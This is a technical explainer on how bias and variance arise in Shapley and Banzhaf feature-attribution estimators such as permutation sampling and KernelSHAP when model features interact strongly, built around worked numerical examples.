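# Bias and variance of feature-attribution estimators when features interact strongly

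## What does an attribution estimator estimate, and what is an interaction?

A feature attribution divides one output of a machine-learning model among the inputs that produced it. If a model predicts that a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, the attribution gives age, education, hours worked and each other feature a number for its share of the prediction. Developers use these shares to debug models. Regulation also creates demand for them. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, cite the European "right to explanation" and the notices that American lenders must give to applicants they reject.

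The most common rule for the division is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of joint work among players. Computing it exactly requires the model's output for every combination of features, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations. Software therefore estimates the shares from a sample of combinations. An estimate is biased if its average over repeated runs differs from the exact share, and its variance is the spread of the runs around that average. Both bias and variance depend partly on interactions, which are effects that appear only when several features are present together.

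### From a prediction to a value function

For a model f and one input with n features, a coalition S is a subset of the features that we keep at their actual values while masking or replacing the rest. The value function v(S) is the model's output after this masking or replacement, and computing it for one coalition counts as one evaluation. In game theory, v(S) might be a company's profit on a day when only the employees in S come to work.

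Most models need a number for every input, so removing a feature requires a convention for replacing its value. Three conventions are widely used. Baseline removal takes the replacement values from one fixed reference input, such as all zeros or the average of the data. Marginal removal averages the model's output over replacement values from the data, regardless of the kept features' values. Conditional removal averages the output only over replacement values that are plausible given the kept features' values.

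This choice changes the attributions. Chen and colleagues take a linear model with an all-zeros baseline and swap the coding of a gender feature, adjusting the model so that its predictions stay the same. For the same person, the attribution to gender moves from 0 to −10. Marginal removal avoids a single arbitrary reference but ignores any dependence between kept and removed features. Conditional removal respects that dependence, but it is harder to estimate, and it gives credit to features that the model never uses if they correlate with features that it does use. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, accept the harder estimation problem because they think the other two conventions put too much weight on the algebra of the model and too little on the statistics of the data. They disagree with users of those conventions about whether an attribution should describe the model or the world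 the model learned from, which cannot be resolved by choosing an estimator. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats how to remove features and how to summarize v into one number per feature as separate choices.

Once the removal convention is chosen, an estimator takes v as given. But the averages in marginal and conditional removal are often estimates themselves. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, for instance, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) average over 50 background rows for their tabular models. The exact attribution is then exact for those 50 rows, and a different set of rows would define a slightly different v.

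### Two ways to summarise v

Adding feature i to a coalition S that lacks it changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of i to S. The Shapley value φᵢ and the Banzhaf value ψᵢ are both averages of this quantity over all coalitions S of the other features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

ψᵢ = Σ [ 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials in the Shapley formula come from orderings. φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i is added, taken over all n! orders of adding the features one at a time. The Banzhaf value gives each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions the same weight and doesn't use orderings.

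A small game makes the difference concrete, and it will serve as the running example. It has three features, each with an indicator x equal to 1 if the coalition contains the feature and 0 if not:

v = x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3

The output is 0 without feature 1, 7 when all three features are present, and 1 otherwise.

Feature 1 therefore adds 1 to the empty coalition, 1 to {2}, 1 to {3} and 7 to {2, 3}. With three features, the Shapley weights of these coalitions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so feature 1's Shapley value is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 7/3 = 3. Feature 2 adds nothing to the empty coalition, {1} or {3}, and adds 6 to {1, 3}, so its Shapley value is 6/3 = 2. Feature 3 is symmetric with feature 2, so its Shapley value is also 2. For the Banzhaf values, every weight is 1/4, so feature 1 gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 7)/4 = 2.5, and features 2 and 3 get 6/4 = 1.5 each.

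The Shapley values 3, 2 and 2 add up to 7, the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. This property, called efficiency, holds for every v. The Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity and gives zero to features without effect. The Banzhaf values 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5 add up to 5.5, since Banzhaf values need not satisfy efficiency.

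The Banzhaf value of 2.5 and the Shapley value of 3 are different estimands, meaning different exact quantities that an estimator can target. A good Banzhaf estimator approaches 2.5 as its budget grows. If someone scores it against 3, the remaining gap of 0.5 looks like a permanent estimation error, but it is the difference between the two estimands. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, hold that no single index suits every practical purpose. They recall that each of the two values also arises from fitting a linear function to v, with different weights and constraints.

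Computing either formula exactly requires evaluating v on all 2ⁿ coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues rearrange the Shapley sum so that each v(S) appears once, and every v(S) has a nonzero weight. In the Banzhaf sum, every weight is plus or minus 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Without further knowledge of v, a single unevaluated coalition could therefore change the result by any amount. Twenty features require 1,048,576 evaluations. The largest data set in the benchmark of Fumagalli and colleagues, on crime in American communities, has 101 features and would require about 2.5 × 10³⁰. At that size, exact values can be computed only by using the model's internal structure, as fast exact algorithms do for decision trees.

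### Interactions as terms of v

The running example is a sum of two products of indicators, and every value function has such a form. The Möbius expansion writes v as

v(S) = Σ a(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

so that the number a(T) enters v(S) exactly when all the features in T are present. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, describes a(T) as the part of the value that the members of T create jointly and that none of its smaller subsets creates. One obtains it from v by adding and subtracting. For a pair, a({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), and larger sets follow the same alternating pattern. An interaction of order k is a term with k ≥ 2 features and a nonzero a(T). The running example has a term of order 1 and size 1, and an interaction of order 3 and size 6.

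The Shapley value divides a term of order k and size c equally among its k members. In a random ordering of the features, the term switches on when the last of its members arrives, and that member is credited with all of c. Each member is last with probability 1/k, so its average share is c/k. Under the Banzhaf value, a member is credited with c whenever the coalition already contains the other k − 1 members. This happens in 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of coalitions, so the share is c/2ᵏ⁻¹. Both values are linear in v, so a feature's attribution is the sum of its shares from each term. In the running example, the interaction gives each feature 6/3 = 2 under Shapley and 6/4 = 1.5 under Banzhaf. Feature 1 gets another 1 from its own term, and the totals match the values given earlier.

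The two rules agree for single features and pairs, because 1/k and 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ are equal at k = 1 and k = 2. They differ from order 3 onwards, and by order 10 each member of an interaction gets a tenth of it under Shapley but 1/512 under Banzhaf. Marichal and Mathonet give a formula that explains this pattern. If each of the other features is present independently with probability p, and h(p) is the average marginal contribution of feature i, then the Banzhaf value is h(1/2) and the Shapley value is the average of h(p) over all p from 0 to 1. For feature 1 of the example, h(p) = 1 + 6p², so the Banzhaf value is 2.5 and the Shapley value is 3. The Shapley average includes nearly complete coalitions, where high-order interactions are active, while the Banzhaf value mostly reflects coalitions that are about half full.

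Splitting interactions evenly among features loses information. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that one cannot tell from Shapley values alone whether a model consists of separate effects or complicated interactions. For example, the interaction-free game 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 also has the values 3, 2 and 2. A feature can even have a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several interactions, if their positive and negative contributions cancel. The size of the interactions in v therefore cannot be determined from the attributions alone.

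The removal convention also affects which interactions exist. For example, the additive model f = a + b outputs 2 at a = b = 1. Suppose its inputs are jointly normal, each with mean zero and variance one, and have correlation 0.5. Under marginal removal, each feature alone gives 1, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Under conditional removal, knowing that a = 1 raises the expected value of b from 0 to 0.5, and vice versa, so each feature alone gives 1.5 and the interaction is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. Enouen and Liu call this a redundant interaction, meaning one that comes from information the inputs share. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal removal creates no interactions in an additive model, however dependent the features are, while conditional removal is guaranteed to create none only if the features are independent.

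If interactions stop at a low order, v has far fewer coefficients. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) counts the coefficients of a game with no terms above order k. With 60 features and no interactions beyond pairs, v has 1,830 coefficients, compared with about 10¹⁸ in general. Allowing three-way interactions raises the count to 36,050.

### When interactions are strong

The Möbius expansion is convenient for computing attributions but awkward for measuring how much the interactions matter, because the variances of its terms don't generally sum to the variance of v. If one of the eight coalitions in the running example is drawn uniformly at random, the term x1 has a variance of 0.25 and the term 6·x1·x2·x3 has a variance of about 3.94. These sum to 4.19, but v has a variance of 4.94 because the two terms are positively correlated.

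The Fourier expansion removes the overlap by expressing v as a weighted sum of sign functions, one for each subset T of the features. The function for T equals +1 if the coalition contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Over uniformly drawn coalitions, any two of these functions are uncorrelated, so the variance of v is the sum of the squared weights for all nonempty T. This sum can be split by order, the size of T. In the running example, order 1 accounts for 2.69 of the variance of 4.94, or 54%, order 2 for 34% and order 3 for 11%.

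Order 2 has a share of the variance even though the example contains no pair term, because a product of three indicators, written in sign functions, has parts of order 1, 2 and 3. "Order" therefore does not mean quite the same thing in the two expansions. They do agree on the highest order present, because Möbius terms up to order k and Fourier terms up to order k describe the same set of functions, a known fact that Fumagalli and colleagues use. For k = 1 these are the linear functions, a constant plus one fixed amount per feature, so the 54% is the part of the variance that a linear function can reproduce. The best linear function under uniform weights is −1.5 + 2.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3, and its feature coefficients are the Banzhaf values.

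| Coalition | v | Best linear fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {2} or {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The mean square of the residuals is 2.25, which is 46% of the variance of v over coalitions. No linear function captures this share of the variance. From here on, "strong interactions" means that this share is large.

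The non-linear share is undefined until we choose how often each coalition counts. Marichal and Mathonet generalise the calculation to features that are present independently with any chosen probability. If each feature in the example is present with probability 0.9, the share drops from 46% to 9%, because most draws are then complete or nearly complete coalitions, which a linear function fits well. If we instead draw the coalition's size uniformly and then a coalition of that size, the share is 32%. Fumagalli and colleagues sample this way because the Shapley value also weights all sizes equally. If we leave out the full coalition, v equals x1 on the other seven, so the share is zero and evaluating those seven cannot reveal the interaction of size 6.

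Behnam proves a related limit for the memories that an AI agent retrieves. If every recorded trial contains the same number of memories, no number of trials is enough to determine any memory's Shapley value. Feature attribution usually avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the coalitions and can evaluate the empty and full ones directly.

The strength of interactions in real models depends a good deal on the type of model. Fumagalli and colleagues used 100,000 evaluations of each value function to recover its Fourier weights. For tree ensembles on tabular data, the squared weights fell quickly as the order increased, with almost nothing beyond order 5. Two neural networks, a language model given 14 tokens of a film review and an image classifier with 16 patches, had a substantial share of their squared weight at higher orders. The recovery method is designed to find a limited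 number of large weights, so these spectra may be missing a long tail of small ones.

Bordt and von Luxburg instead measured the average order of the Möbius terms, weighted by their absolute size, for four types of classifier on four small data sets. Nearest-neighbour classifiers had a very high average order and tended to be less accurate than an additive model with no interactions, so strong interactions do not indicate a better model. Strong interactions are also hard to measure when v is itself an average over data. On an artificial checkerboard function with a single seven-way interaction, averaging over a million samples was enough to detect the interaction reliably but not to measure its size precisely.

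## How does the error split into bias and variance?

Suppose we estimate the Shapley values of the running example, v = x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3, from one random ordering of its features. Feature 1 gets 1 for its own term, and whichever feature arrives last gets the 6 from the interaction. The estimate is therefore (7, 0, 0), (1, 6, 0) or (1, 0, 6), each with probability 1/3. These average to the exact values (3, 2, 2), so the estimator is unbiased, but every run is off by 4 for one feature and by 2 for the other two. Each feature's estimate has a variance of 8.

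To separate bias from variance in general, let φ̂ be the vector of n estimated attributions, φ the vector of exact ones, and E[φ̂] the average of φ̂ over repeated runs. The error of one run is

φ̂ − φ = (φ̂ − E[φ̂]) + (E[φ̂] − φ)

The first bracket changes from run to run and averages to zero. The second is the bias, which is the same in every run. Squaring the sum gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product, and the product averages to zero because one factor is constant and the other averages to zero. Adding up over the features leaves

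E‖φ̂ − φ‖² = ‖E[φ̂] − φ‖² + Σ Var(φ̂ᵢ)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over the n features. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the sum of the variances. For a single ordering of the example it is 0 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 24, and averaging t independent orderings reduces it to 24/t.

The formula leaves out the covariances between the features' estimates, which matter when comparing two attributions. In a single ordering, only one feature can receive the interaction. The difference between the estimates for features 1 and 2 therefore has a variance of 24, whereas independent errors would give 16.

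### Unbiased and consistent estimators

An estimator can be unbiased without being consistent. If it draws only one ordering, its expected value is exact, but its variance stays at 8 per feature however large the budget is.

An estimator can also be biased at every budget and still be consistent. Suppose we average t orderings and multiply the result by t/(t + 1). This factor pulls every estimate towards zero, but it approaches 1 as t grows. In the example with one ordering, the shrinking also reduces the expected squared error of feature 1's estimate from 8 to 4.25, which consists of a squared bias of 2.25 and a variance of 2. The gain depends on the game, though. If feature 1's own term were 11 instead of 1, its Shapley value would be 13, and halving the estimate would raise the expected squared error from 8 to 44.25.

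*ShaplEIG* (2026) describes accepting some bias for a lower total error as common in Shapley estimation. Its proposed estimator fits a flexible surrogate to v and picks the most informative coalition to evaluate next, which makes it consistent but not unbiased. Drawing the coalitions at random with known probabilities and reweighting the results would correct the bias from this selection.

In both cases the bias goes to zero as the budget grows. If it settles at a nonzero value instead, the square of that value is the error floor.

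### Measuring the two parts

Measuring bias and variance separately requires a game small enough to compute the exact values φ. The estimator is run R times with fresh samples. The squared distance between the average result and φ estimates the squared bias, and the spread of the results around their average estimates the variance.

The average of R runs is itself noisy, however. If V is the sum of the variances in a single run, the average still has a variance of V/R, and the measured squared bias comes out at

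‖E[φ̂] − φ‖² + V/R

on average. For feature 1 in the example, V is 8, so 50 runs of the unbiased estimator show a squared bias of about 0.16. If we compute the variance by dividing by R, it averages 7.84, and the two parts still add up to 8. The total error is right, and only the split is off.

Without a correction, estimators with high variance look more biased than they are. Subtracting an estimate of V/R, the variance divided by the number of runs, from the estimated squared bias corrects this, although the result can be negative. More runs also help, but slowly. If the true bias is 0.1, its square is 0.01, and with a variance of 8 it takes 800 runs to reduce V/R to 0.01.

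Averaging the absolute errors of the runs would be a worse mistake, because for an unbiased estimator with normally distributed errors, that average is about 0.8 standard deviations no matter how many runs one makes. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) give this average as the formula for the empirical bias in *Shapley Values*. They describe the biases in their plots as negligible, so they presumably averaged signed errors there.

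### KernelSHAP and its unbiased version

KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, fits a linear function to sampled values of v and uses its coefficients as the attributions. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) examines whether this estimator is unbiased. The question is difficult because the fit multiplies one average over the sampled coalitions by the inverse of another. The first average is a vector b that records, for each feature, the output of the coalitions that contain it. The second is a matrix A that records how often each pair of features occurs together.

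Both averages are unbiased, but inverting a noisy quantity introduces bias. For example, a number that is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability averages 0.5, but its reciprocal averages 2.08 rather than 2. Covert and Lee noticed that A depends only on how one draws the coalitions, not on v, so their unbiased KernelSHAP computes A exactly and estimates only b. Its result is linear in b and therefore correct on average. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) simplified this estimator to a weighted sum of the sampled outputs.

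Covert and Lee proved that the original and unbiased versions of KernelSHAP are both consistent if v is bounded. They also proved that the unbiased version has zero bias and a variance that falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of sampled coalitions. They could not prove a bound on the bias or a rate for the variance of the original version, and relied on experiments.

They first explained a single prediction about a person's income from census data, running each estimator 250 times. They used estimates from runs long enough to converge as the true Shapley values. Variance made up most of the error in both versions, and KernelSHAP's variance was much lower. They then repeated the measurement on 100 predictions from each of three data sets, with 256 samples per run and 100 runs per prediction. The table gives the mean squared bias and variance, with a column for the squared bias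 that an unbiased estimator should show after 100 runs.

| Data set | Unbiased version: squared bias | Unbiased version: variance | Its variance divided by 100 | KernelSHAP: squared bias | KernelSHAP: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0002 | 0.0208 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.0007 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |
| German credit | 0.0026 | 0.2561 | 0.0026 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 |

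In the table, the unbiased version has a higher measured bias than the biased one. Covert and Lee attribute this to estimation error, and the table supports their explanation, since the measured squared bias equals the variance divided by 100 to every printed digit.

KernelSHAP's variance is lower than the unbiased version's by a factor of roughly 30 on the census data, 20 on the bank data and over 1,000 on the credit data. Its error depends only on the part of v that a linear function doesn't explain, while the unbiased version's error depends on all of v. Any bias in KernelSHAP is negligible next to this difference in variance, but it may not be negligible next to KernelSHAP's own variance. Rounding to four decimals allows a squared bias of up to 0.00005, which would be about a quarter of KernelSHAP's variance on the credit data.

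The experiment also did not vary the strength of interactions. If v is linear, KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values once the sample determines the fit, so its bias and variance both come from interactions. All three models in the table were boosted trees, and Fumagalli and colleagues measured little weight on high-order interactions in tree ensembles. The low bias that Covert and Lee observed may not hold for models with stronger interactions.

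Mayer and Wüthrich later filled in part of the missing theory by showing that the estimator is not strictly unbiased, for a technical reason. At any sample size, the sampled coalitions may not determine a unique fit, and an estimator that sometimes has no unique result cannot have a correct average. In the running example, this happens when every draw is either the same single feature or its complement. The probability is 3/3ᵐ for m draws, or about 1 in 20,000 for ten draws. The argument does not show how large the bias is when the fit succeeds.

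Their second result is more useful in practice. They show that KernelSHAP's error, multiplied by √m, approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, which confirms the rate that Covert and Lee had conjectured. They also give a formula for the covariance matrix. To test the formula, they computed the exact Shapley values for a game with four features and an exponential value function, then ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes between 256 and 65,536. The formula predicted the observed standard deviations well even at 256 samples, and the bias was negligible. However, this is an easy case because a game with four features has only 14 coalitions besides the empty and the full one, so 256 draws cover each of them about 18 times on average.

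For realistic numbers of features, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) writes the error of many estimators as a leading term with mean zero plus a remainder. Any bias therefore comes from the remainder, which is exactly zero for unbiased KernelSHAP. For a slightly regularised KernelSHAP, the paper bounds the expected square of the remainder by about n²/m², ignoring logarithmic factors, while the leading term has variance of order n/m. Doubling the budget m thus halves the variance of the leading term and cuts the bound on the squared bias to a quarter.

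The bias becomes negligible once the number of samples exceeds the number of features, n, by some logarithmic factors. This supports what Covert and Lee observed, and it holds for any bounded v, including one with strong interactions. But the bound contains unspecified constants, and it guarantees little when the number of samples is only a small multiple of n.

### Error in the value function

So far v has been exact, but marginal and conditional removal usually supply only an estimate v̂ from a finite set of background data. If φ(v) denotes the exact Shapley values of v, the total error is

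φ̂ − φ(v) = [φ̂ − φ(v̂)] + [φ(v̂) − φ(v)]

The first bracket is the sampling error. Evaluating more coalitions reduces it but doesn't change the second bracket. A benchmark that computes exact values for v̂, like that of Fumagalli and colleagues, measures only the sampling error.

The effect of an error in v̂ on a Shapley value depends on how the error varies between coalitions. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) expresses the variance of a Shapley value as a weighted sum of the variances and covariances of the marginal contributions. If each of the eight evaluations in the running example had an independent error with a variance of 1, feature 1's Shapley value would have a variance of 5/9, because the errors partly average out. An error that shifts all eight outputs equally would cancel, while an equal shift in only the coalitions with feature 1 would be added in full to that feature's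 attribution.

Interaction terms are much more sensitive to these errors. The Möbius coefficient of a set of k features adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs at full weight, so the same independent errors give it a variance of 2ᵏ, which is 4 for a pair and 32 for a set of five. Real errors are not independent, since evaluations often share background data, but the calculation helps to explain an observation by Bordt and von Luxburg.

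A nearest-neighbour classifier was decomposed three times, with each evaluation averaged over 500 background samples, then 5,000, then all 133,549 training samples. The decomposition with 500 samples contained interactions of orders 4 and 5 that partly vanished with 5,000. Using all the training data hardly changed the decomposition further. The terms for single features were already precise with 500 samples, while many small high-order terms were still imprecise with 5,000.

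The comparison covers one classifier on one data set, and Bordt and von Luxburg judged it from plots. They saw the same pattern with an artificial checkerboard function, where a three-way interaction produced spurious lower-order effects when there were few samples. These effects disappeared as the number of samples increased. Too little background data can therefore make a model's interactions look stronger than they are, and an estimator that runs on v̂ is affected by the spurious interactions as well as the real ones.

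*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (2024) divides the second bracket further, taking conditional removal as the correct definition of v. "Observation bias" is the difference between the attribution from the data at hand and the attribution the same method would give with unlimited data. "Structural bias" is the error that would remain with unlimited data because the method makes a false assumption.

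In a toy example of observation bias, a model ignores one of its two features. The data set has 100 records, including one outlier with a prediction of about 10. No other record shares the outlier's value of the ignored feature, so a conditional average based on that value includes only the outlier. The ignored feature receives an attribution of 5, half of the prediction, instead of 0.

Structural bias can arise when a dataset records one quantity in two units, such as a price in two currencies. Two linear models that always give the same output can put most of their weight on different columns. A method that assumes the features are independent credits mainly the first column in one model and mainly the second in the other, whereas conditional removal would credit both columns equally. The difference between the two models' attributions is an error only if attributions are meant to describe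 the data rather than the model.

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Baseline removal needs no background data, so it has no observation bias, but it makes a strong assumption. Estimating the conditional average with a flexible surrogate makes weaker assumptions but needs more data. In experiments with boosted trees on bike rentals and census incomes, the observation bias of the methods with simple assumptions leveled off quickly as the data grew. On the census data, the surrogate's observation bias was still much higher than theirs at the largest size tested. Even after training on the full data set, the surrogate also gave high importance to an added pure-noise feature at its rare extreme values.

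Nobody can measure structural bias directly on real data, because the true conditional averages are unknown. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* instead measures the share of artificial inputs that a classifier can tell apart from real records. When marginal removal filled in the missing features, the share was 54% on the bike data and 45% on the census data. A high share shows that v̂ depends on the model's behaviour far from real data, but not how wrong the attributions are.

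The "bias" in these two terms is not always bias in the sense defined by repeated runs. Much of the observation bias counts as variance if every run draws new background data, because it then differs between runs, but it counts as bias if all runs share one background set. Covert and Lee used this for global explanations, where v is an average over a whole data set. They drew a new data point for each sampled coalition instead of computing the full average each time, which converged much faster in their experiments. The unbiased version of KernelSHAP remains unbiased under this scheme because the data error becomes part of the variance.

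### Averaging over many explanations

Developers often average attributions over many inputs to see which features matter in general. Because Shapley values are linear in v, the average of the exact attributions is the exact attribution of the averaged value function. If N estimates have independent errors, a variance of V each and the same bias, the expected squared error of their average is

bias² + V/N

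With a variance of 8 and a bias of 0.2, a single attribution has an expected squared error of 8.04, almost all of it variance. The average of 1,000 attributions has an expected squared error of 0.048, of which 0.04 is squared bias. A bias that is negligible in one explanation can dominate the error of a global summary. An unbiased estimator with a high variance may therefore be better for the summary, even if it is worse for each input.

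Averaging explanations over many inputs partly cancels biases that differ in sign from one input to the next, but a false assumption tends to push all explanations in the same direction, so its bias remains. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* explained 100 predictions on each data set. On the bike data, two features had a correlation of 0.99, and every method that ignored dependence gave much more importance to one of them. On the census data, two features held the same information on different scales, and these methods gave importance to only one. Averaging over more predictions would have reduced the variance of these summaries but not their bias.

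Sampling errors may also be correlated across inputs if the software evaluates the same sampled coalitions for every input. If each error has a variance of 8 and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average never falls below 0.8, however many inputs are added. Drawing new coalitions for each input removes this limit.

The benefit of averaging also depends on keeping the signs of the attributions. A common measure of global importance is the average absolute attribution, which prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, but also prevents errors from cancelling. For a feature whose exact attribution is always zero, normally distributed errors with a variance of 8 produce an average absolute attribution of about 2.3, and averaging over more inputs does not reduce it. The variance of the individual explanations becomes bias in the summary, and only reducing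 that variance can reduce the bias.

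## How do interactions raise the variance of sampled estimates?

The simplest estimators fit no surrogate and instead average sampled outputs, or differences between outputs, with weights that make the estimate unbiased at every budget. Interactions can therefore affect their error only through the variance. This effect differs greatly between estimators that sample differences and those that sample single outputs.

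### Sampling orders of the features

Permutation sampling adds the features one at a time in a random order, starting from the empty coalition, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's estimate is the average change in output when it is added, taken over t random orders. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) developed the method for games in general in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*. Mann and Shapley had already used Monte Carlo sampling in 1960 to study voting in the electoral college, as Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) recount in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*.

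One order requires n + 1 evaluations and gives every feature one marginal contribution, because the output after one step is also the output before the next. If the software stores the outputs of the empty and full coalitions, each later order needs only n − 1 evaluations.

If v is additive, a feature changes the output by the same amount wherever it comes in the order. A single order then gives the exact Shapley values, so the variance is zero. More generally, if the features fall into groups that don't interact with each other, every order gives the exact total for each group, and only the division of that total among the group's features is random.

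All the variance of permutation sampling therefore comes from interactions. A member of a Möbius term of order k and size c receives all of c with probability 1/k and nothing otherwise, so the variance of its contribution is

c² · (1/k) · (1 − 1/k)

For feature 1 in the running example, v = x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3, this gives the variance of 8 per order found earlier.

| Order k | Mean contribution | Variance | Variance ÷ squared mean |
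|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | c/2 | 0.25 c² | 1 |
| 3 | c/3 | 0.22 c² | 2 |
| 10 | c/10 | 0.09 c² | 9 |

The absolute variance of each member's sampled attribution is highest for a pair. But as the interaction order k rises, the attribution shrinks faster than the noise, and the variance of a single sample relative to the squared mean is k − 1. To bring the standard deviation down to 10% of a member's share, permutation sampling needs 100 permutations for a pair and 900 for an interaction of order 10.

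When a feature belongs to several interactions, their variances do not simply add up, because the same order decides all of them. The variance for feature i is

Σ a(T) · a(U) · [ 1/|T ∪ U| − 1/(|T| · |U|) ]

summed over all sets T and U that contain i, including T = U. The bracket is never negative, so interactions of the same sign reinforce each other's noise. In the game 6·x1·x2 + 6·x1·x3, each pair alone would give feature 1 a variance of 9, but together they give it 24. If the second term is −6·x1·x3 instead, the variance is 12. Feature 1's Shapley value is then zero, so an attribution of zero can be as hard to estimate as a large one.

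### Sampling one feature at a time

Another method, described in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023), estimates each feature's Shapley value separately. For feature i, it draws random feature orders, takes the coalition S of features that come before i in each order, and averages v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over the draws. Each sampled contribution has the same variance as in permutation sampling, and additive functions again cause no noise. But each draw requires two evaluations and serves only one feature, so sampling one contribution for every feature takes 2n evaluations instead of n + 1.

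With 12 evaluations in the running example, permutation sampling completes three orders, and its estimate for feature 1 has a variance of 8/3, or about 2.7. Separate sampling takes only two draws per feature, so the variance is 4. It also loses the efficiency property, since its estimates no longer add up to the exact total in every run.

Separate draws have the advantage that the errors of different features are independent, which they are not in permutation sampling. With permutation sampling, the estimated difference between features 1 and 2 has a variance of 24 after one order and 8 after three. Two separate draws per feature also give a variance of (8 + 8)/2 = 8. The extra contributions from permutation sampling therefore do not help rank these two features unless the software also reuses the two stored outputs.

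### Using every evaluation for every feature

Both methods use each evaluation for one or two marginal contributions. Maximum sample reuse (MSR) instead samples coalitions and uses each output for all n features. In its simplest form, for the Banzhaf value, it subtracts the average output of the sampled coalitions without feature i from the average output of those with it. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) gives a general formula that covers the Shapley value by weighting each output according to the coalition's size and the probability of drawing it.

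Unbiased KernelSHAP is an estimator of this kind. It evaluates the empty coalition and the full coalition N exactly and samples the rest. The weighted sum in *SHAP-IQ* can be simplified to

φ̂ᵢ = [v(N) − v(∅)]/n + average of 2H · (xᵢ − s/n) · v(S)

where s is the size of the sampled coalition S, xᵢ is 1 if S contains feature i and 0 if not, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). The draws follow KernelSHAP's distribution, under which a size s has a probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)).

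In MSR, a coalition S that contains feature i raises the feature's estimate in proportion to the whole output v(S), and one that lacks it lowers the estimate in the same way. The parts of the output unrelated to feature i therefore cancel only on average over many draws. In permutation sampling, they cancel within each difference because the two coalitions differ only in feature i. Witter and colleagues accordingly find that the variance of marginal sampling depends on the squares of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), while that of MSR depends on the squares of v(S), which are usually much larger.

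The additive game 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 has the same Shapley values as the running example, so it is a useful comparison. With three features, unbiased KernelSHAP draws each of the six coalitions of size 1 or 2 with probability 1/6. To estimate feature 1's Shapley value, it multiplies the output by 2 for {1}, by −1 for {2} and {3}, by 1 for {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and by −2 for {2, 3}. The products are 6, −2, −2, 5, 5 and −8, with a mean of 2/3. Adding 7/3 from the full coalition gives the correct value of 3, but the variance of the products is 25.9.

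| Value function | Permutation sampling, variance per order | Unbiased KernelSHAP, variance per sampled coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 | 0 | 25.9 |
| the same plus 10 | 0 | 365.9 |
| the same minus 3.5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3 | 8 | 0.6 |

Adding 10 to every output leaves the Shapley values and marginal contributions unchanged but raises the variance of unbiased KernelSHAP fourteenfold. The constant cancels on average because the six multipliers sum to zero, but it does not cancel within a single draw. Subtracting 3.5, the average output of the six coalitions, removes most of the variance. The remaining variance of 1.4 comes from the effects of features 2 and 3, which still vary between draws.

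The constant matters because classifiers often output probabilities far from zero. Suppose a model with 100 features outputs about 0.9 for every coalition, so that all the exact attributions are close to zero. With Covert and Lee's version, whose covariance formula uses the raw outputs, each estimate still has a standard deviation of about 0.03 after 10,000 evaluations. *SHAP-IQ* first subtracts the output of the empty coalition, which removes any constant without extra model evaluations. This subtraction cannot reduce the variance of 25.9 in the first row of the table, because the empty coalition's output there is already zero.

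The last row reverses the ranking, but only because the running example has no other features. Its interaction is active only in the full coalition, which unbiased KernelSHAP evaluates exactly. If we add seven features that have no effect on the output, the interaction also appears in many sampled coalitions. With 1,100 evaluations, enough for 100 complete orders, the standard deviations are:

| Feature | Permutation sampling | Unbiased KernelSHAP |
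|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| each feature without effect | 0 | 0.24 |

Unbiased KernelSHAP still estimates feature 1 more precisely, because it uses all 1,100 outputs for that feature while permutation sampling has only 100 contributions. But the interaction now also adds noise to unbiased KernelSHAP's estimates for features outside the interaction, which permutation sampling estimates as exactly zero in every run. Summed over all ten features, permutation sampling's variance is a little over half that of unbiased KernelSHAP.

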